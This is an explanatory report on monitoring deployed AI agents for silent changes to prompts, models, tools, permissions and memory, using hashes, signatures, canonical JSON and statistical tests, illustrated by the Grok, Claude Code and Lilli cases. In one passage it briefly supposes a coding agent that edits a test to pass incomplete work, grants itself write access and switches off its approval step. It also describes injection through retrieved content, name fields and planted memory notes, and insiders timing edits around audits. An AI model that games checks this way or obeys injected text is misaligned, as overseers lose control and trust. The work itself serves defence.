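# Monitoring deployed AI agents for unannounced changes to their prompts and settings

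## What an AI agent consists of and what a check of it covers

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or sending a message, and other software carries them out. Companies usually test an agent before they deploy it, and some have an outside auditor certify it. But much of what determines an agent's behavior is in text files and settings that someone can edit in a minute, without retraining the model or giving users any visible sign. Monitoring for unannounced changes means keeping a record of the agent as it was when it was tested or certified, and regularly comparing the running agent with that record. The method depends on the agent's components and how much of them the person making the comparison can see.

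### The parts of an agent

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's loan-screening agent that pulls an applicant's credit history, verifies income and fills in the application. The agent pauses before each write to the bank's systems so that a person can approve it.

The agent's central component is the model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The bank probably rents access to the model from a provider through an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves a named model. Before any applicant's file arrives, the model receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives it ahead of any user message. For example, the system prompt might include an instruction to refer every applicant with debts above 40% of income to a human underwriter.

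The harness is the software around the model that builds its prompts, manages its context (the text in front of the model at a given moment) and runs its tools. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model alone cannot carry a task from one call to the next or act on anything. The harness calls the model, executes the action the model has chosen, returns the result and calls the model again, in a loop. The choice of harness can greatly affect how well the same model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. That comparison did not equalize computing effort, but an older benchmark also showed a gap between harnesses. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for them and 6.7% in a general-purpose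 one.

Tools are the functions the model can call, and permissions determine which calls go ahead automatically, which need approval and which the harness blocks. Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word), and reasoning settings control how much it works through a problem before answering. The harness may also give the model retrieved documents, such as the bank's credit policy, and notes from earlier sessions, known as memory.

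| Part | In the loan assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial model behind an endpoint | The model provider; the bank, by choosing another version |
| System prompt | Lending rules and cases to refer | The bank's staff |
| Harness | The program that assembles each file and runs the loop | The bank; the harness supplier, through an update |
| Tools | Credit-bureau lookup, income check, form filling | The tool suppliers; the bank, by adding or removing tools |
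| Permissions | Reading is automatic, writing needs approval | The bank's staff; in some systems, the agent |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Randomness, answer length, reasoning effort | The bank; the provider, where the bank relies on defaults |
| Retrieved documents | Credit policy, uploaded payslips | Whoever owns or uploads the documents, including applicants |
| Memory | Notes on earlier applications | The agent, in the course of its work; the bank's staff |

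An agent's configuration is everything about it that someone can set without retraining: the system prompt, model version, sampling and reasoning settings, tools and permissions. Usage of "harness" varies. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", so it counts prompts, tools and settings as parts of the harness. Listing them separately helps with monitoring because different people control them.

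Many of those people do not work for the bank. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts attackers by what they can reach. An insider can edit prompts and configuration directly, a supplier can ship a compromised plugin, the owner of a web page or document can hide instructions in it, and someone who takes over an outside service can alter what it returns. Honest mistakes and routine updates reach the agent through the same channels. Tools deserve particular suspicion because a supplier can alter a tool that the bank has already vetted and still trusts. Security researchers call this a "rug pull."

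The agent may also alter itself. Gertler and colleagues imagine a coding agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look minor on its own, but someone who compared the end state with the original would see that the agent had gained authority and lost a safeguard.

### Verification, baseline and silent change

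A point-in-time verification is a test, audit or certification that covers an agent only as it was configured on the day of the check. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach their assurance document to a single deployment, identified by its model and version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the time the configuration was in force. A product with read-only test credentials would count as a different deployment from the same product with live credentials. Banks have little official guidance on such checks, and the model-risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

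The baseline is the stored record of the verified agent, and it can hold the configuration, samples of the agent's behavior, or both. Later checks can compare only the parts of the agent that the baseline covers. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes starting from a map of everything the agent depends on, including its schedules and the systems that use its output. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a certificate should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and what would count as a material change.

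A silent change is a change to a deployed agent that nobody announced to the people who rely on it. It can be deliberate, accidental or malicious. The 2025 edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok are a well-known case. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, uses the narrower term "definition drift" for an edit to the prompt, model, tools or configuration made after approval that does not trigger a new review.

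One way to look for an unannounced change is to compare configurations, which shows whether anyone has altered the recorded parts. The other is to compare behavior, which shows whether the agent now responds differently. Most commercial monitoring tools for agents do a version of the second by tracking speed, cost and errors, and Quadri points out that they can miss a one-line edit to a system prompt.

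An agent's configuration and behavior can easily change independently. An employee who fixes a typo in the system prompt changes the configuration but probably not the behavior. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a trading agent's model, tools, credentials and software configuration stay the same while instructions in retrieved content increasingly steer its actions. Unchanged behavior also doesn't prove that a change was legitimate. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) describes an unauthorized party submitting a copy of an agent with the original's memories and behavior intact. Checking whether a change was authorized therefore requires looking at approvals as well as the agent's answers.

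### Who can see what

The operator, or the organization that configures and runs the agent, can inspect it most closely. If the bank built the loan assistant itself, its staff can open every file they control: the prompt, settings, tool list, permission rules, and harness code. They can compare these with the baseline and find a difference of even one character.

A business customer sees less. If the bank had bought the assistant from a software vendor, it would have an endpoint to send applications to and its own logs of what it sent and received, but it normally wouldn't see the vendor's system prompt. The logs may still record a model name or the agent's tool calls. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, which provide more information than the answer alone.

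An ordinary user, or an outside auditor without special access, can run only black-box tests, which use nothing except the questions sent to a system and the answers it returns. Outsiders can learn more if the operator cooperates by providing an attestation, a signed statement, usually from secure hardware, of which software or configuration is running.

One organization often occupies more than one of these positions. The bank that wrote its own system prompt is an operator with respect to the prompt but a customer with respect to the model, which runs on the provider's machines. The bank can read the model's name in its settings file but can't inspect the model itself. So even an operator with full access to its own files needs some of the methods that outsiders use.

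### Hashes, signatures and statistical tests

The basic tool for anyone who can see the files is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if any character of the file changes. With the common SHA-256 method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The fingerprint of a 20-page system prompt is also 64 characters long, so one comparison checks the whole prompt for edits. A hash can show that the text changed, but the operator needs a stored copy of the text to see what changed.

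A hash offers little protection if the person who edits the prompt can also replace the stored hash. To deal with this, the auditor can add a digital signature by signing the hash of the approved prompt with a private key that only the auditor holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A bank employee who rewrites the prompt can compute a new hash but cannot produce the auditor's signature on it.

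People who see only an agent's answers need statistics to detect a change, because the answers vary even when nobody has touched the agent. They usually use a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source. Suppose an auditor sent one borderline application to the loan assistant five times on the day of the check, and all five answers were "refer to an underwriter." Today the auditor sends it five more times and gets "clear" every time. If nothing has changed, all 252 ways to divide the ten answers into two groups of five are equally likely. Only 2 of them separate the referrals from the clears completely, so the probability of such a split is 2 in 252, or about 0.8%.

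That figure is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. It is often misread as the probability that the agent is unchanged. If the assistant had referred the application four times on the first day and once today, the p-value would be 52 in 252, or about 21%, which is too high to be strong evidence of a change.

The auditor also has to choose a cutoff for the p-value, below which the test reports a change. With a 5% cutoff, the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test reports a change when nothing has changed, is up to 5%. A daily test could therefore produce about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more real changes. With five answers on each side and the 5% cutoff, the test would miss an edit that raised the chance of a referral from 20% to 80% about 62% of the time. With twenty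 answers on each side, it would miss the edit less than 10% of the time. More answers to the same question do not help, however, if the edit affects only self-employed applicants and the test application comes from someone with a salary.

### Where the idea comes from

Comparing a running system with a stored record is an old practice in computer security. Around 1990, administrators of Unix machines kept checklists of each file's length, owner and date of last change, but an intruder with full control of a machine could alter a file without changing any of these. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a tool, first released in November 1992, that also stored fingerprints of the files' contents, recomputed them on a regular schedule and listed the differences. The fingerprints had to be long because finding an altered login program with the same 16-bit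 checksum took 0.42 seconds on a workstation of the time. No accidental matches appeared among the 128-bit fingerprints of 254,686 files. Administrators kept the database on read-only media so that intruders couldn't alter it, and set rules for changes to ignore, such as the growth of log files. After reviewing a legitimate change they updated the database, a step that Kim and Spafford warned against automating too far. Tripwire caught several intruders and, to its designers' surprise, administrators who had changed files or settings without telling anyone.

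*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalog from the US standards institute NIST, turns the same idea into requirements for organizations. Control CM-2 covers the baseline configuration, a documented, formally reviewed and agreed specification that the organization updates when it installs or upgrades components. Control SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information, and a response decided in advance. One of its enhancements lists digital signatures and signed hashes as ways to protect integrity. NIST is now adapting the catalog to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in agencies' vocabulary). The project's page lists a concept paper and an outline for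 predictive AI. A volume on agents is due later, and NIST (2026) expects to finish the series in 2027.

Much of this applies directly to agents, because a system prompt is a file, and so is a list of tools or permissions. An operator can fingerprint these files, keep the baseline fingerprints where the people who edit prompts cannot access them, exempt the parts that are supposed to change, such as memory, and update the baseline after each approved edit.

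The assumption that an unchanged file means unchanged results does not carry over to AI agents. *Phronix* (2026) describes a language model as "stateless and stochastic", sampling its answer afresh on every call. The loan assistant may refer an application at nine o'clock and clear the identical application at ten, with every setting the same. The bank therefore cannot infer an edit from a different answer, or count on the same answer because the fingerprint matches. Fingerprints also cover only what the operator holds. Quadri's system hashes 18 fields of an agent's definition and explicitly leaves out changes in the behavior of the provider's model, in the tools' environment and in the collection of retrieved documents. The bank could fingerprint its own credit policy, but not a model on someone else's machines. To detect a change in that model, it has to compare answers, and collect enough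 of them to tell a real change from chance.

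## Why a single verification goes out of date

Most changes to deployed agents probably never become public. The well-documented ones come from a few companies that published explanations after users complained or a researcher reported a problem, so the record leaves out changes that nobody noticed. Even so, the known cases show how long a change can last and what kinds of checks can miss it.

### Edits that skipped review

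In February 2025, users noticed that Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and that replies to posts on X, was playing down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it had briefly censored sources that accused the two men of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved edit to the prompt.

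xAI removed the edit, but Grok's answers did not fully return to what they had been. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects retraining or some other hidden control. A routine model update or different search results could also explain the shift, and outsiders couldn't tell these apart from the answers alone.

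The next edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. That day Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it. xAI already required a code review for prompt changes, but it acknowledged in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that someone had bypassed the review. The company promised stricter controls and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and it began publishing its prompts.

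xAI gave a start time for the May edit but no end time. The Decoder reported on May 16 that the company had restored the earlier prompt, so the edit lasted about two days at most. Its effects may have gone beyond South Africa. On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder suggests that a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" may have caused both. The evidence for that instruction is weak, because it comes from Grok's own account of its prompt and chatbots can invent such things. xAI has not clarified whether the two were connected.

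In the third incident, in July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. xAI removed content in response, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'*, an article about a later episode.

### Changes that passed their tests

In spring 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse at its work, even though nobody bypassed a review. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, describes each change and the checks that came before it.

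On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7, after 34 days. A dialog in the product explained the change, but only people using the product would see it. If a company had approved Claude Code after testing it at high effort, the people who approved it might not have heard about the new default.

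The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic's engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once, but the program cleared it again on every later turn. The agent gradually lost the record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, two levels of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after the change.

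The third change, on April 16, was one instruction in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, its engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

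At least one of the three changes was active on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt.

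An announced change can also put a verification out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, so that the software, instead of the user, decides which actions go ahead. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* reports that in the company's own study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers rejected only 13.6%. The new default may well be safer, but an auditor's certification that assumed a person approves each action would no longer describe how the tool works by default.

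Defaults can also differ between versions of a model. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, runs at medium effort unless the developer chooses otherwise, while Opus 5 ran at high. A developer who had never set the effort level would get the new default on switching models, without editing the application's code. The switch need not make results worse, since Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work in Anthropic's tests. But a check of the old model at its old effort level is weak evidence of how the new model behaves at its own default.

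### Faults on the provider's servers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's customers could get worse answers from the same model without having changed anything themselves. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the company's models.

The longest fault began on August 5, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, after 30 days, but the rollout to all platforms took until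 September 18.

Two more faults appeared in late August. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question asked in English might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle. It lasted up to eight days, depending on the model. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Willison (2025) quotes a company status notice that dates the effects on Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5.

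Anthropic normally checks such updates with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

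The severity also depended on where a customer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google on August 31 would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, while many of Anthropic's direct customers were getting degraded answers.

### Changes that need no new software version

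Many companies review an application again when they release a new version. That procedure fails if someone can change an agent's behavior without a release.

In February 2026 the security company CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found 22 web addresses that required no login. One had a flaw that let outsiders insert commands into database requests. Within two hours the agent could read and write to the whole production database, which also held Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten a prompt with one database command. Lilli had been in use for more than two years, and McKinsey's own scans had not found the flaw.

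CodeWall counts 95 configurations across 12 model types, which Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes as 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from dramatic results. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous agent exploits SQL injection in McKinsey AI platform Lilli* notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or working example of the attack. However, CodeWall told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended its post before publication, which makes a serious error less likely.

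No evidence has emerged that anyone rewrote the prompts. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and reports that the firm fixed it within hours. With help from an outside forensics company, McKinsey found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data, but the statement does not address whether anyone altered the prompts. To find out, a company needs earlier copies of its prompts or a reliable log of edits to them. Wharton recommends keeping version histories and audit trails.

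A July 2026 case involved an actual change. A security researcher using the name Cereblab discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, was uploading programmers' entire code repositories, including their edit history, to cloud storage. The Russian-language report *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) states that, with a 12-gigabyte test repository, the request to the model took about 192 kilobytes while the upload reached 5.1 gigabytes. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the transfer.

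A few hours after publishing these findings, Cereblab repeated the tests and found that the uploads had stopped. xAI's server had started sending two new settings that switched off uploading. The company had not released a new version of the program, and it gave no official notice of the change. Musk later promised to delete the data that users had already uploaded.

This unannounced change made the product better for its users, but it also reversed the result of a security test within hours. The program on the user's computer stayed the same, so its hash would have matched before and after. xAI could presumably turn the uploads back on in the same way.

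### The chance that a periodic check coincides with a change

An organization that repeats its verification every quarter will probably still miss a change that lasts only a few days. Suppose an auditor runs a short check every 90 days, and the timing of the checks is unrelated to when changes happen. A check takes place during a 4-day change only if the change begins in the 4 days before the check, so the probability is 4/90, or about 4%. In general, the probability is the length of the change divided by the interval between checks, up to a maximum of 100%.

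| Change to Claude Code | Lasted | Check every 90 days | Check every 30 days | Check every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limits in the system prompt | 4 days | 4% | 13% | 57% |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 15 days | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 34 days | 38% | 100% | 100% |

The three changes partly overlapped, and at least one was active on 41 days, so a check every 90 days had about a 46% chance of falling on one of them. For Grok's May edit, the chance was about 2% even if the edit lasted two full days. A permanent change would still be active at the next check, but that check would come 45 days later on average.

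The calculation assumes that nobody times a change around the check. Someone who knows when the auditor will visit can restore the approved prompt for the day and remove it afterward, which reduces the chance of detection to zero no matter how often the auditor visits. Unpredictable dates help prevent this, but the auditor still has to check often to catch short changes.

### Why a check at the right time can still pass

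The percentages in the table are upper limits on how often a check would detect a change. To get the actual detection rate, the auditor multiplies each percentage by the probability that the check fails while the change is active, which was low for several of the documented changes.

Some changes affect only situations that the test does not include. The bug that discarded Claude Code's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Most automated tests run each task from start to finish without a break, so an auditor could run them every day for 15 days and never trigger the bug. A test can also miss a change because it uses the wrong channel. Anthropic's three changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products but not the interface developers use to call the model directly, so a test through that interface would have passed throughout.

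The version under test may also differ from the one that customers use. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the lost reasoning, an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most sessions, even in tests of external builds. An internal-only experiment also made the bug harder to reproduce. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same build as the public.

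Other changes are too small to stand out from ordinary variation. Suppose an agent completes 80% of test tasks before an edit and 77% afterward, and an auditor runs 100 tasks each time. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the scores by nearly six percentage points. A test for a drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect this three-point drop only about 13% of the time. If the edit lasted 4 days and the auditor tested every 90 days, the overall chance of catching it would be about 0.6%. Even if a check took place while the edit was active, the auditor would need about 2,300 tasks in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Reusing the same tasks reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

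An auditor can also miss a fault that affects a small share of requests because none of the test requests happen to encounter it. In early August, when Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, an auditor who sent 50 separate requests had about a 33% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. At the 16% peak, the same auditor would have reached one about eight times on average. However, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so 50 questions in one conversation were closer to a single request. The chance of reaching a wrong server that way was near 0.8% in early August and 16% at the peak. An auditor who did reach one would still have had to recognize that the answers were worse.

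The Grok edit of May 2025, by contrast, was so conspicuous that a handful of questions about baseball or television might have exposed it, but only if someone had asked them on the right day. Frequent short tests suit changes like that one. For a rare or subtle change, the choice of questions and the number of answers matter at least as much as the schedule.

### What a one-off verification is still good for

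A thorough verification can include tests that are far too expensive to repeat every day. For the loan assistant, experienced underwriters could review several hundred decisions, and testers could leave sessions idle, upload misleading payslips and try to talk the agent into skipping an approval. They could also measure the effect of each line of the system prompt, as Anthropic's engineers did when they found the harmful length limits. For a 40-line prompt, they would test the full prompt and one variant for each line, which would take about 94,000 tasks at 2,300 per version. An organization might do this before launch or after a major change.

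Verification can also find weaknesses that nobody has used yet. An outsider could edit Lilli's prompts, but this didn't show in its answers, so comparing them daily would not have revealed the problem. CodeWall found it by examining who could write to the database. An auditor of the loan assistant could similarly ask which employees and suppliers can change each part, and whether the system records their edits.

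A verification also gives later tests a baseline. Because the first round of tests had recorded what the same program did a few hours earlier, Cereblab could show that xAI had switched off the uploads. After Grok's February edit, testers could compare its new answers only with earlier ones that people happened to have saved.

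## Recording a baseline and comparing the live configuration with it

An operator with access to an agent's configuration can record it on the day of the verification, rather than rely on whatever answers people happened to save. A program can then compare the running agent's configuration with that record in well under a second. Suppose the bank built its loan assistant itself. It would list the fields that affect the assistant's behavior, put them in a standard form, hash and sign the result, and store it where the people who edit prompts have no write access. It would also collect a set of the assistant's answers on the same day.

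### Choosing the fields

A hash detects edits only to the fields it covers, so the bank has to choose those fields carefully. KYA, the open-source governance system that Quadri describes, hashes fields such as an agent's system prompt, its model, the tools it may and may not use, its level of access, how closely people supervise it, and the other agents it can delegate to. KYA leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details, which change even when nobody edits the agent.

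Quadri counts 18 fields but lists 19. None of them covers sampling settings, reasoning effort or memory, so a hash of these fields would not have changed when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. The list does include the agent's name and description, so renaming the loan assistant would trigger an alert.

The bank could instead include everything that affects what the model reads, how it generates an answer, or what the agent may do. For the loan assistant, that means the prompt, the exact model version, the sampling and reasoning settings, the tools' descriptions and code, the permissions, and the harness version. The bank should also record the actual value of each setting it leaves at the provider's default, because a blank field wouldn't show that the default had changed.

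Retrieved documents belong on the list if the bank controls them. Dehghantanha counts a company's store of searchable documents, the system prompt and the model's weights among the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole agent. The bank could hash each page of its credit policy and add those hashes to the record. An applicant's payslips are different for every application, so they stay out of the record.

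### Putting the fields in canonical form

Programs can write the same settings to a file in different ways. If one puts the model first and another puts the prompt first, the two files will have different hashes, which would cause a false alarm. The bank avoids this by converting the settings to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing them, before it computes the hash.

KYA uses the rules that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, set out for JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields. A program sorts the fields by name, including any fields nested inside others, removes the spaces and line breaks between them, and writes each number in one fixed way. Suppose the bank's settings file looks like this on the day of the verification:

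```
{
  "system_prompt": "Refer applicants with debts above 40% of income.",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09-14",
  "temperature": 0.20,
  "tools": ["credit_lookup", "income_check"]
}
```

A month later, a software update saves the same settings in another order and writes the temperature, which controls randomness, in another notation:

```
{"tools": ["credit_lookup", "income_check"],
 "temperature": 2e-1,
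 "model": "example-model-2026-09-14",
 "system_prompt": "Refer applicants with debts above 40% of income."}
```

Both files have the same canonical form, which is a single line (wrapped here to fit the page):

```
{"model":"example-model-2026-09-14","system_prompt":"Refer
applicants with debts above 40% of income.","temperature":0.2,
"tools":["credit_lookup","income_check"]}
```

The two results are identical, so they have the same hash and the update causes no alarm. If an employee then changes the sentence in the prompt to read "above 45% of income", the canonical form differs by one character and the hash is completely different.

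The rules keep the order of items in a list, so moving "income_check" ahead of "credit_lookup" would change the hash. This is probably the right choice for an agent, because the harness may present the tools to the model in that order. The rules also preserve text exactly, so adding a space at the end of the prompt changes the hash. Replacing an "é" stored as one character with an "é" stored as an "e" and a separate accent also changes it, even though the two look identical on screen.

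In rare cases, the conversion can hide an edit to a long number. JSON programs following these rules keep only about 16 significant digits, so 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing long numbers as text, and the bank should do this for any it records, such as the seed for a random-number generator.

### Signing and storing the record

The person who approves the configuration signs a record that contains its hash. It helps if this record also contains a version number, the date, and the hash of the test report. The test report should in turn state the hash of the configuration that the testers used, so that anyone who reads it a year later can tell whether it describes the agent that is running now. Without this link, the bank could have a properly signed configuration and a thorough test report that belong to different versions.

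The version number matters because an old signature stays valid. Suppose version 6 of the bank's prompt cleared some applicants who should have gone to an underwriter, so the bank replaced it. Someone could put version 6 back with its genuine signature. To catch this, the comparison program has to check that the running version is the latest approved one.

The signing key and the stored record should be out of reach of the people who edit prompts. McKinsey stored the prompts for its assistant Lilli in a database that outsiders could write to, and a baseline in the same database would have been just as exposed. KYA stores every version of an agent's definition in an append-only history, so if the operator returns to an old prompt, KYA saves it as a new version. Each entry has two timestamps, one from the program that reported the change and one from the database that stored it. A large difference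 between them can indicate a delay, a wrong clock or a backdated entry.

KYA also keeps a log in which the code attached to each entry depends on the entry before it and on a secret key. Anyone who alters an old entry without the key breaks the chain. But the operator holds the key and could rebuild the whole log with a false history. Quadri acknowledges this and notes that customers who need outside proof publish the chain's latest value in a separate public log. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a similar log. It detected every kind of edit they tried but missed the deletion of the most recent entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

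### Collecting answers on the same day

The provider may later change the model, even if the bank's own files stay the same, and the bank can't query the old agent after that. The bank should therefore collect sample answers on the day of the verification. For example, it could send 50 test applications 20 times each and save all 1,000 answers. With each answer it should save the tool calls, the time, the model version the endpoint reported, and the log probabilities if the endpoint returns them.

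Each test should be a separate request, because the messages in one conversation may all reach the same server. Spreading the requests over the day also lets the bank compare the morning's answers with the afternoon's. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the agent was probably too unstable to serve as a baseline. The bank should also compute the configuration hash before and after the session, in case someone edits the assistant during it.

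### Prompts that the harness assembles for each call

Many system prompts do not exist as a finished text until the agent runs. The loan assistant's prompt might start from this template:

```
Today is {date}. You are assessing an application from {name}.
Refer applicants with debts above 40% of income.
```

The harness fills in the date and the name, so the finished prompt and its hash differ for every applicant. The bank therefore needs to hash the template and compare that hash with the baseline. It also needs to check the finished, or rendered, prompt by filling in the approved template with the values from its logs and confirming that the result exactly matches the text the harness sent. This second check detects code that adds a sentence after the harness has filled in the template, which a hash of the template would miss.

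The inserted values need their own rules. The date should be today's date, and the name should match the application and have a maximum length. Otherwise an applicant could enter an instruction to the model in the name field, and both checks would pass because the harness had filled in the approved template correctly. Length limits make this harder but do not prevent it, and free text such as a cover letter is much harder to restrict.

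If the bank is testing a friendlier prompt on 10% of applications, the baseline needs the hashes of both approved prompts and the share of applications that each should receive. Someone who raised the share from 10% to 100% would change the assistant for most applicants without editing either prompt. Larger systems build prompts from optional paragraphs. Ten such paragraphs allow 1,024 combinations, so hashing each paragraph and the code that chooses among them is more practical than hashing every combination. The bank will not have tested all 1,024 prompts, though, and matching hashes do not mean that an untested combination works well.

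### Model names that point to changing versions

Some providers offer a model under a general name that always points to the newest version, and also under dated names that are supposed to stay fixed. If the bank's settings use the general name, the provider can replace the model without any change to the bank's files. The bank should use a dated name where there is one, and record the version that the endpoint reports with each answer. A change in the reported version is a reason to compare the agent's answers with the baseline, even if the hash matches.

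A dated name is still only the provider's label, and it would not have revealed Anthropic's server faults in 2025.

### Memory that the agent is supposed to rewrite

The loan assistant's notes on earlier applications change every day in normal use. If the bank included them in the main hash, it would get an alarm after almost every application. But leaving memory out altogether is risky, because the model reads it like any other text. Dehghantanha lists writable memory as a way for attackers to redirect an agent's goals or plant instructions that persist across sessions. A note such as "applicants from this employer need no income check" could have the same effect as an edit to the system prompt.

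One compromise is to fix the rules for memory and let the contents change. The baseline would record who can write to the memory, how long a note can be, and which kinds of notes the assistant may keep. The harness would log every new note with its time and the application that led to it, in a chained log like KYA's, so that nobody could rewrite an old note undetected. A rule that notes may contain only facts about an application, not instructions, would make suspicious notes easier to find. However, the rule would be hard to enforce perfectly with a program, since people can phrase an instruction as a fact.

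The bank can also save a copy of the assistant's memory on the day of the verification. Later it can run the same test applications with the saved memory and with the current one, keeping everything else the same. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, changes to the memory have affected how the assistant decides cases. The assistant might have learned something useful, or someone might have planted a note, so a person has to read the new notes.

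### When to run the comparison

The bank can compare the live configuration with the baseline when the assistant starts, at regular intervals, or before every call to the model. Suppose the assistant handles 40 applications an hour around the clock and restarts every two weeks, and someone makes a lasting edit to the prompt just after a check has passed.

| When the check runs | Applications affected before the next check, at most | What it can miss |
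|---|---|---|
| At start-up | 13,440 | Any edit that someone makes and reverses between restarts |
| Every hour | 40 | Any edit that someone makes and reverses within the hour |
| Before every call | None, if the harness sends the exact text it checked | Changes to anything outside the hash |

A start-up check works well only if the agent loads its whole configuration when it starts and never reads it again, but many agents load or reload settings later. xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads by sending new settings from its server, and a start-up check of the program could have missed that change. An hourly check can detect such changes if the comparison program can read the settings, but it has only about a 17% chance of catching an edit that lasts 10 minutes.

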